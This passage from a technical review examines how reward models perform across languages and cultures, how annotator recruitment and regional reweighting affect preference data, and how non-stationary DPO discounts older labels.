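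The evaluation covered about two dozen reward models of three kinds. Classifiers are the usual type of reward model, and implicit reward models are policies trained with DPO. Generative reward models are language models that take two answers as input and output which one is better.

All the reward models tested did worse outside English. Generative models lost 3 points on average and 6 at most, while classifiers and DPO-trained models lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 in the worst cases. Some gaps between individual languages were larger than these averages. One classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in Spanish and 64% in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the test, scored between 82% and 85% in all 23 languages.

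Limited language skill seems to be the main cause. The models tended to do better in languages with more training data, and their average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points on chat and safety but only 2 on reasoning, where the answers are easier to verify. Part of the loss comes from translation errors in the test. Accuracy fell another 1 to 3 points when the researchers used a weaker translation system, and Google Translate presumably introduces some errors too. They didn't test human translations.

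Gureja and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether people in other countries prefer different answers. When native speakers judged a sample of the translated pairs, they agreed with the English labels on 84% of pairs in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. In most disagreements, the native speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety items were meant to test. After they also removed badly translated items, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Changing the labels this way is sensible for testing one safety standard in many languages, but it removes the disagreements that could reveal regional preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they do not test cultural preferences.

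Reward models' language skills have improved since 2024. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that a classifier from the Skywork series averaged 88.2% over the 23 languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo in the original study. The classifier's preference data were entirely in English, but it was built on Qwen3, a multilingual language model. A reward model may therefore not need preference labels in a language to judge answers in it competently, provided that the underlying model already knows the language. Newer models are not always better, however. Among recent generative judges, Qwen3.6 reached 90.8% and Magistral Small 78.9%.

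### The same judge in two languages

Equal accuracy in two languages does not mean that a model makes the same choices in both. A model that is right on 80% of pairs in English and 80% in Hindi could be wrong about the same pairs each time, or about entirely different ones, in which case its choices would match on only 60% of pairs. To measure this, Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

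Here $p_o$ is how often the model makes the same choice in English and in the other language, and $p_e$ is how often this would happen by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a model whose choices match 85% of the time has a kappa of 0.7.

No model chose with full consistency across languages, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B was about 5 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B on average, but its choices changed more between languages. Most changes occurred in ordinary chat, with fewer in reasoning and safety. Apart from translation errors, the answers had the same meaning in every language, so a developer who saw the model's labels change between English and Indonesian could easily mistake the effect of language for a difference in preferences.

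A reward model can also favour answers because of their language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, translated answers about cultural knowledge into ten languages and scored every version against the original prompt. All the classifiers they tested scored the translations somewhat differently, and two favoured English.

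A reward model's bias toward one language matters less if developers compare only answers in the same language. For example, if a reward model adds 2 points to every English answer, the bonus cancels out when both answers are in English, but it can decide the result when one is in English and the other is in Thai. A policy trained against such a reward model might learn to answer Thai questions in English.

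Shan and Shao point out that a rubric's wording and format can also affect the scores a model judge gives. A developer who translates both the rubric and the answers would therefore need to test each change separately to know which one affected the scores.

### Matters of taste

If language skill were the only obstacle, reward models trained mainly in English should do well in English. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the M-A-P group, tests this for creative writing with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. The researchers removed texts with grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Expert annotators then scored the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers kept a pair if at least two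 of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

Four classifiers averaged 52.7% accuracy, with similar results in English (about 52%) and Chinese (about 53%). Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. In contrast, leading reward models reach about 95% on RewardBench, where errors and safety violations often make the worse answer easy to identify.

Three generative reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better:

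| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the score for generative reward models in general, but this is the best model's score in English. The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Reasoning may help, but the weakest of the three scored at chance in Chinese, and the three differ from each other by more than the average generative model differs from the average classifier.

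The classifiers' average also calls for some caution, because one of them, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. Its English scores are almost identical to those of a much larger Skywork model in every genre, which may be a reporting error. A third classifier, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. The large differences between genres that the paper reports are partly noise, because the scores for Chinese poetry, which range from 18% to 90%, are consistent with a sample of only about 11 pairs.

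Still, the results make a low score abroad harder to explain. A reward model that predicts taste poorly in English will probably predict it poorly in Mexico too, even if Mexicans and Americans want the same things. To show an effect of country, researchers need to subtract the model's score on similar questions at home from its score abroad.

### Culturally grounded preferences

Several recent benchmarks test whether reward models recognise what is appropriate in a particular culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built one called CARB, which covers ten cultures, each paired with one language. It has 8,576 prompts about everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

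The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and the best classifier averaged 73.0%. All the leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest area, and results there varied most between cultures. English had no clear advantage. Qwen3-235B scored 83% on the German set, 72% on the English one and 70% on the Arabic one. Because the questions differ between cultures, these scores cannot be used to rank how well the model serves each group of people.

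Some reward models seem to reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Researchers edited 100 answers from each of three cultures. In one version they changed the key cultural fact but kept the name of the culture, and in others they kept the fact but removed the name, reworded the answer or changed its language. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the others. The best models' scores followed this pattern, but weaker models' scores changed more when the wording, name or language changed than when the fact did.

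CARB is closer to a test of cultural knowledge than of preferences. Language models wrote all the answers, using reference material about the culture for the correct answer and mismatched material for the wrong ones. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed on more than 80% of them, but nobody asked people in each culture which answer they would rather get from a chatbot.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by leaving the relevant custom unstated. In one example, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the model has to advise whether to open it right away. According to the benchmark, the custom is to open it in front of the group, but general reward models preferred an answer that suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

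To test how useful reward models are in such situations, the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On their benchmark, NormCompass, answers picked at random had an average rating of 3.60 out of 5. Using seven general reward models to choose among eight answers raised this to between 3.61 and 3.82, depending on the model. On CultureForest, another 2026 benchmark of social customs, random choice scored 56.9, while all seven models scored slightly lower, at 55.3 to 56.7, and did even worse when choosing among 16 answers.

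Polite wording may explain part of this. Yuan and colleagues wrote three answers to each question, all similar in style and length. One followed the custom, one was sensible but vague, and one went against the custom. General reward models could often distinguish the answer that followed the custom from the vague one, but were much less reliable at distinguishing it from the one that went against the custom.

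Model size does not seem to be the main obstacle. A 0.6-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers trained on such scenarios outperformed all seven general models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. On NormCompass it had the advantage of training on labels from the same kind of automatic GPT evaluator that produced the final ratings, but it also came first on CultureForest, which has its own scoring method.

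These benchmarks treat a documented custom as the right answer, although many people don't follow their country's customs. They would mark a German's preference for opening presents at home as wrong. The automatic evaluator agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This shows that the evaluator can apply a stated custom, but not that most people in each of the 19 cultures would want advice based on that custom.

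### Effects on the trained policy

A reward model's mistakes affect users only if they change the policy. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined how preference training, including RLHF and DPO, affected an earlier generation of models' performance on English dialects, other languages, and opinions from and about countries around the world. The training created disparities between dialects and between countries' opinions, but it improved the models' abilities in several languages.

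Later work has confirmed the benefit for languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used their English-trained reward model to label answers in seven European languages, then trained two multilingual models on the labels with DPO. The policy generated 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the larger trained model, EuroLLM-9B, beat its original version in all seven languages, winning between 54% of comparisons in Danish and 58% in Dutch. The smaller model won between 56% and 66% of its comparisons. With Magistral Small as the judge, EuroLLM-9B's win rates fell to between 51% and 57%, and the smaller model lost narrowly in Danish and English. EuroLLM-9B also improved slightly on standard tests in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, languages that were not in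 its preference training.

These gains concern competence more than regional preferences. The open-ended prompts covered coding, mathematics and creative writing, and the answers were judged by language models rather than by speakers of each language. Preferences collected in English may well transfer to a Danish question about coding but not to one about family life.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 17 policies from the same starting model, each with a different reward model, and tested them on questions about local knowledge and culture. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, which measures general multilingual accuracy, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results. Their scores on CARB, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. General multilingual accuracy therefore tells a developer little about how a policy will handle cultural questions. The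 CARB figure may be higher partly because the researchers used GPT-4o both to help build the benchmark and to rate many of the policies' answers.

Yuan and colleagues found much larger effects when they trained three policies with a general Skywork reward model:

| Policy | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest | Multiple-choice cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 → 3.52 | 56.2 → 24.0 | 73.1 → 76.7 |
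| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 → 3.60 | 60.1 → 29.4 | 69.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 → 2.77 | 39.9 → 31.9 | 55.8 → 61.8 |

CultureForest scores fell by half or more for two of the three policies. But all three gained cultural knowledge and two improved on NormCompass, so the training probably didn't make them generally worse at dealing with other cultures. When the same reward model only picked the best of 16 existing answers, the CultureForest score fell by less than 2 points, so the large falls appeared only when a policy could adapt its answers to the reward model. Some of the loss may also come from answers in the wrong format, which the researchers blame for a small drop on CultureForest in another run.

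Research has moved more slowly on the remaining question from 2024, which is whose English and whose opinions a model favours. M-RewardBench and CARB both treat English as a single variety, so they cannot detect whether a reward model gives lower scores to Nigerian or Indian English. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested only finished models, so the skew in values it found could have been present before any preference training.

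### How serious are the failures?

Changing the language lowers accuracy by a few points for the best reward models and by more than ten for the worst. In six of the seven countries that Oh and colleagues tested, reward models predicted people's choices slightly better than chance. Xu and colleagues motivate their training method with a stronger claim than these measurements support so far. They say that shifts in preferences, including those between regions, cause catastrophic alignment failures in many real applications.

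A reward model with 50% accuracy is useless rather than harmful. If the OpenAssistant model chose between two answers for Mexican participants, it would pick the one they preferred about as often as a coin toss would. Only an accuracy clearly below 50% would mean that the model tended to favour the answers they liked less. Chakraborty and colleagues did find accuracies that low, but with simulated groups designed to disagree. No comparable result exists for a real country with an adequate sample.

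The drop on CultureForest is the closest result to a catastrophe, but it appears on one benchmark, and the same policies improved on others. Preferences had not changed between training and testing. The drop came from a reward model that misjudges social customs.

A reward model's accuracy can understate the harm from a policy trained on it. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, however large the gap in scores, and a fully trained policy can give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even when its score is only modestly higher. If most people in a country reject that answer, users there would seldom get the one they prefer.

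## Does it help to recruit annotators in more countries?

Recruiting annotators in a country where a reward model works badly can help, because a model cannot learn preferences that nobody has recorded. How much it helps depends on which tasks the new annotators do, whether the developer records where they live, and how much the answers they compare differ from one another.

### Who labels now

Few developers publish the locations of their annotators, but NVIDIA has done so. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They listed each country's share of the annotators for four types of task, and five of the countries show how uneven the shares are:

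| Country | General | Science and engineering | Coding | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% | none |
| China | none | none | none | 12.9% |

India supplied 19.9% of the coding annotators but only 2.8% of the general ones, so a difference between Indian and American labels could come from either the country or the task. If every annotator did the same amount of work, coding would make up about 73% of the Indian labels and 14% of the American ones. The answers to coding requests were also longer on average. If Indian annotators tended to see and choose long answers, that might only be because they mostly judged code.

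The vendor varies with the country too. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the first three types of task, and another firm, Translated, recruited those for tasks in other languages. Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer "better", while Translated's mostly chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. Since all the annotators in China worked for Translated, differences between their labels and those from other countries could be due to the country or the vendor.

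NVIDIA's data cleaning also removes some of the disagreement that wide recruitment could reveal. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the three labels that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose 70% of a population prefers the first answer, everyone's preference is equally strong, and five people judge the pair. The three kept labels will favour the first answer 84% of the time. This filter catches careless work, but it also makes a majority look larger than it is.

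### Three public datasets

Earlier preference datasets recorded much less about annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH, the public Anthropic data on helpful and harmless answers:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
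| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Links labels to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

Most of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset came from 28 people, and nobody outside the company can tell who gave which label. PRISM has a much wider reach, with participants who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Country of residence is more useful than country of birth to a developer who wants to match annotators to users.

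Community Alignment covers only five countries but in much greater depth, with 1,192 annotators in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. They judged answers by their own opinion rather than a company's guidelines, which makes the labels better evidence of what people want. Ten or more people judged some of the prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. But even if ten annotators all lived in one country, the standard error for a single pair of answers would be about 16 percentage points on the share who prefer one to the other, so regional differences still have to be estimated over many prompts.

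A sample recruited in a country may not resemble its population. Every annotator had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked quality by reading explanations in English. In France, half the annotators had at least some postgraduate education and only 6.5% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. In India, 69% were men. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

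To reduce these imbalances, Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of collection in autumn 2025, aimed at groups that the first round, in spring, had largely missed. The mix of annotators therefore differed between the rounds. If older people prefer different answers, the labels would differ too, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Public voting sites gather labels more cheaply. On LMArena, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. According to *mR3* (2025), 52% of a set of about 140,000 votes from the site involved conversations in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. But an English conversation might come from London, Lagos or Manila. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. The site's developers want to collect tens of thousands of votes in each of several other European languages. They are also considering optional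 questions about users, but their examples, broad categories and familiarity with AI, would not distinguish a voter in Paris from one in Dakar.

### Does wider participation change the result?

Some evidence suggests that who takes part matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group of PRISM participants choosing one language model for a whole national sample. Larger and more representative groups chose models that gave a better distribution of welfare, especially for minorities. The simulation covered only the United States and the United Kingdom. Because the groups chose between finished models, it also does not show how much a model would improve if developers trained it on more representative labels.

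The five-country survey found similar values in every country, but participants in the United States picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Part of this gap may come from translation or from less careful choices, since someone choosing at random among four answers would pick the default 25% of the time. Still, a developer who recruited only in the United States would overestimate how popular the model's default answers are elsewhere.

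For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive questions. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, rather than to train a model directly. The participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes where the rankings differed, but it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among participants for later research.

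The later dataset from this study shows what a summary of shared preferences can leave out. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned participants' ratings and comments into rubrics, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full rubric includes both giving relevant Islamic context and avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it. A shorter version, limited to about four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short rubrics often reflect participants' dominant views.

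They also tested the rubrics on new answers. The answer with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of comparisons, both among the original participants and among 297 new ones from 31 countries. This suggests that rubrics from one international group work about as well for another. But there were fewer than ten new participants per country on average, which is too few to show whether the rubrics work badly in any particular country.

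### Reweighting labels to match users

Developers do not have to recruit annotators in exactly the same proportions as their users. If they know where each annotator lives, they can give more weight to labels from under-represented regions. Let $s_c$ be region $c$'s share of the training labels and $u_c$ its share of the users. The developer multiplies the loss for each label from that region by

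$$k_c = \frac{u_c}{s_c}$$

Weighting labels by region works for both the reward-model loss in RLHF and the DPO loss. Suppose region A supplies 70% of the labels but has 40% of the users, and region B supplies 30% of the labels but has 60% of the users. Labels from A get a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and labels from B get 0.6/0.3, or 2.0. In the earlier two-region example, these weights lower the pooled preference for answer 1 from 69% to 48%, the same figure the developer would get by recruiting annotators in proportion to users.

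Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because fewer people determine more of the result. The effective sample size, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n} = \frac{1}{\sum_c u_c^2/s_c}$$

Suppose region A supplies 70% of the labels but has 40% of the users, and region B supplies 30% of the labels but has 60% of the users. Weighting the labels to match the users reduces the effective sample size to 1/(0.16/0.7 + 0.36/0.3), or 70%, of the original, so 1,000 labels are worth about 700. If all the users lived in region B, the developer would have to ignore region A's labels and could use only 30% of the data.

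Community Alignment is well suited to reweighting by country. If annotators in each of its five countries supplied similar numbers of labels, giving the countries equal weight would leave an effective sample about 91% as large as the actual one. The general part of HelpSteer3 would be much harder to reweight. Fewer than 0.05% of its annotators, at most three people, are in Egypt. If 2% of a product's users lived there, each of those annotators' labels would need a weight of more than 40, and the effective sample would fall below 57% of the actual one. The result would also depend heavily on those few people's preferences. Reweighting can't help with China, because the general part has no annotators there.

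Weighting labels by country can also change the mix of tasks, because country and task type are confounded. If a developer tripled the weight of every Indian label in HelpSteer3, coding would rise from 22% to about 27% of the weighted data, although users were asking for no more code than before. Calculating the weights separately for each type of task avoids this, but it leaves fewer labels in each group and doesn't increase the number of general annotators in India.

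Reweighting has less effect on a model that memorises its training data, because doubling the loss for a single label doesn't change which answer that label marks as better. The weights matter when the model has to fit one rule to conflicting labels, which is another reason to stop training early.

Even with perfect weights, users still disagree. In the two-region example, perfect weights switch everyone from answer 1 to answer 2, which raises the share of users who get the answer they prefer by only 4 percentage points. The gain is much larger if the annotators and users live in very different places. If every user were in region B, the same switch would raise that share from 20% to 80%.

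### Diverse annotators, similar answers

Annotators can only choose between the answers a developer shows them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the label will reflect something else, such as length or tone. Adding annotators from countries that are more religious would not solve this.

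Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase these figures.

Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to get a traditional one. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $q$, the chance of at least one among $n$ independent answers is $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is the same for every prompt, a 15% chance with four answers implies that $q$ is about 4%, and the developer would need about 22 answers per prompt to raise the chance to 60%.

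Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with only four answers by asking the model to write all four at once and make them represent diverse values. Survival values appeared in 53% of these sets of four. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent replies from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o was asked to write four different replies together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

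### What models learn from each set of answers

To find out whether this variety improves training, the researchers took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and paired them with three sets of answers:

- independent answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B
- the original PRISM answers, which came independently from 21 models
- deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3 70B

GPT-4o acted as the annotator and, for each set, chose the answers closest to one of four targets: secular-rational, traditional, self-expression or survival values. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models with four methods. They put ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, followed that fine-tuning with DPO, or followed it with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's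 on 608 other prompts. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4o rated the adapted model no closer to the target than the original.

The results for DPO, with the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 70-billion-parameter model second, were:

| Target values | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
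| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

Averaged over all three fine-tuning methods, win rates were about 53% with independent answers from one model, 56% with answers from 21 models, and 75% with deliberately different answers. Using 21 models added little because they tend to express the same values. The paper says win rates rose from near chance to around 70–90%, which is right for most of the results. But with secular-rational values as the target, fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached only 55% to 57%, perhaps because the original models already leaned towards those values and had less room to change.

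Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable. It worked well for self-expression values, with win rates of 77% and 86%, but for survival values the smaller model scored 43%, below the 49% it reached with the answers from 21 models.

The comparison is fairer for some methods than for others. Reinforcement learning on independent answers often made the models collapse into refusals, so the researchers usually used a stronger KL penalty for those answers, which also kept the models closer to their starting point. But the benefit of deliberately different answers did not depend on this difference in penalty. For traditional values, the penalty was the same with independent and deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the win rates still rose from 51% to 83% for the smaller model and from 62% to 79% for the larger one. DPO used the same penalty for every set of answers.

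A more important limitation is that GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final evaluation. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it matched their labels 86% of the time for one pair of values and 78% for the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the same judge twice suits their purpose, because if a model can't learn the judge's preferences even when that judge evaluates it, the candidate answers must lack the necessary information. This makes the failure with independent answers convincing. The success with different answers is weaker evidence because no person confirmed that they preferred the results. GPT-4o also applied one goal consistently, while real annotators disagree with one another.

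The instruction to represent diverse values also matches what the test measured. The instruction may do little for preferences about humour, length or directness, which might differ more between two countries. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, but their training experiments rely on GPT-4o's choices, so the experiments don't show whether the new human labels produce a model that suits people in all five countries.

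### The cost of deliberate variety

Some theoretical guarantees for RLHF and DPO require answers to be drawn independently. Negatively correlated sampling, in which a model is asked for answers that differ from one another, breaks this condition. Without independence, the Borda count result from Shirali and colleagues no longer applies, and the distortion that Gölz and colleagues studied has no upper bound.

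Unlimited distortion is a worst case, not a prediction, and independent sampling has a serious failing too if it never produces the answer that some users want. But the theory is still a reason for developers to be careful about which answers they show together. For example, if a traditional answer is always paired with an extreme secular one, its score will depend partly on how much people dislike the secular answer. Community Alignment reduces this risk somewhat because the first set of answers in each conversation contains one default Llama answer and three deliberately different ones, so annotators can compare the alternatives with an answer that users would normally see.

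## Does it help to give old labels less weight?

To reweight labels by region, a developer has to know where each annotator lives. Dates are easier to record, and a developer can use them to give recent labels more weight than old ones. This works well in experiments where preferences change and the newest labels match the preferences at test time. It is riskier with regional data, where the labels may have changed only because the developer hired annotators in a different region.

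### How the discount works

Son and colleagues developed non-stationary DPO, a version of DPO that discounts labels by age. They start from the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's reward also depends on the time step $t$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The labels come from steps 1 to $T-1$, and the aim is to learn the rewards at the current step, $T$. To do this, the developer multiplies each label's DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

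$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\;\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the step at which the annotator gave label $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and each step back in time multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Developers can also use these weights in RLHF by applying them to the reward-model loss.

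In several of their experiments, Son and colleagues used 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. With equal numbers of labels at each step, the weight is distributed as follows:

| Steps | Share of the labels | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 33 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 34 to 66 | 33% | 14.4% |
| 67 to 100 | 34% | 83.0% |

A label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, or roughly three months if each step is a week. The unequal weights also cut the effective sample size to about 39% of the actual number of labels, so 10,000 labels count as about 3,850.

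### What the theory guarantees

A low $\gamma$ leaves too few labels to learn from, while a high $\gamma$ lets outdated labels distort the result. Son and colleagues prove a bound on the combined effect on regret, the difference in expected reward between the best policy for current preferences and the policy that the method produces.

The bound depends on how much preferences can change in total. If $\theta^*_t$ stands for the parameters of the best policy at step $t$, the total drift is at most $B_T$:

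$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\big\|_2 \le B_T$$

Preferences may change suddenly or gradually, provided that the sum stays within this limit. With $n$ labels and $d$ features describing each answer, the regret is then at most of the order

$$d\; B_T^{1/2}\; n^{-1/4}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result holds with high probability when the developer sets $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so greater drift calls for a heavier discount.

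If the total drift $B_T$ stays fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods for unchanging rewards need only four times as many, because their bounds are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Son and colleagues say in their conclusion that their rate matches other approaches that assume stationarity, but it matches only the rate for DPO with randomly corrupted labels. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows with the dataset and the bound never shrinks.

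The proof also makes several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt.
- The features and weights are bounded, and only one set of weights fits the best policy at each step.
- The reference policy produces answers that vary in every feature.
- Every step has a minimum and a maximum number of labels.
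- The developer knows $B_T$ in advance.

A real language model is not log-linear in a fixed set of features, and nobody knows how much preferences will drift. The developer therefore has to choose $\gamma$ by judgement or by testing several values.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with eight features. Four of them determined preferences during the first 33 steps, and the other four gradually replaced them during the next 33. The formula for $\gamma$ gives about 0.94 here. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the developer would not have needed to know the drift precisely.

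They then trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on three kinds of data. The geographic test used GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of survey questions. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, moved gradually towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil over the next 33, and then followed that country's opinion. To turn survey answers into preferences, the researchers compared the shares of people who chose each option. If 30% of a country chose one option and 20% another, the simulated annotator had a 60% chance of preferring the first.

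On new questions, non-stationary DPO predicted the second country's preferences with a reward accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference. This may be because the test used step 101, which never appeared in training, so the model would have had to work out the trend and extend it.

The gain is modest, and the test favours the method because the researchers kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. A discount would have much less to correct for everyday requests like those in the five-country survey, where preferences were similar. The researchers also did not compare the method with DPO trained only on the second country's labels, which would have shown how much of the available improvement the discount achieved.

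The other two datasets simulated a change in preferences by switching from one automatic judge to another. For UltraFeedback, a set of prompts and answers, the reward model PairRM supplied the early labels, and another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the later labels and the test labels. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. When the two judges disagreed on a larger share of pairs, ordinary DPO learned more of the old preferences, while non-stationary DPO stayed above 50%.

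The weights explain most of this:

| First step with new preferences | New labels' share of the data | New labels' share of the weight, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If every preference reversed at step 81, 80% of the labels would contradict current preferences, but they would carry only 35% of the weight. If the reversal came at step 88 or later, the old labels would carry most of the weight, and the same discount would no longer be enough.

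The third dataset used the harmlessness prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, with labels that changed from an ArmoRM score for helpfulness to one for safety. Across the two datasets, the gap between non-stationary DPO and methods that ignore time reached 20 percentage points when the change was recent and most preferences reversed, and was over 10 points when preferences changed gradually.

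However, for the harmlessness prompts, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer rarely knows. For a change at step 81, the formula gives 0.76, so labels from just before the change get less than 1% of the newest labels' weight.

Son and colleagues also ran a control in which preferences did not change. Non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, and they conclude that using it will not hurt when drift is too small to matter. This is probably true of large datasets like theirs, which had 10,000 training labels. But the test set had only 500 pairs, so a loss of two or three points would have been hard to detect. Giving old labels less weight would leave a country that has 300 labels with the equivalent of about 116, and the loss there could be substantial.

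### When the annotators change but their preferences do not

The geographic test simulates drift by replacing American preferences with German ones, but the Americans in the data don't change their preferences. If a real dataset looked like this, it would most likely be because the developer had hired annotators in the United States first and in Germany later, which is a mix shift.

Discounting old labels treats a mix shift and preference drift the same way. In both cases, the old labels disagree with the new ones, and the method gives the new ones more weight. The developer wants this after preference drift, but it may be wrong after a mix shift, depending on where the users live.

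Suppose annotators in region A supply the labels at first and annotators in region B gradually replace them, on the same schedule as in the geographic test. As in the earlier two-region example, 90% of people in region A and 20% in region B prefer answer 1.

| | Region A's share | Preference for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, all weighted equally | 49% | 54% |
| Labels, with $\gamma = 0.95$ | 8% | 25% |
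| Users, if half live in each region | 50% | 55% |
| Users, if all live in region B | 0% | 20% |

If half the users live in each region, the undiscounted labels are almost exactly right. The discount makes the model favour answer 2, which lowers the share of users who get the answer they prefer from 55% to 45% overall, and from 90% to 10% in region A.

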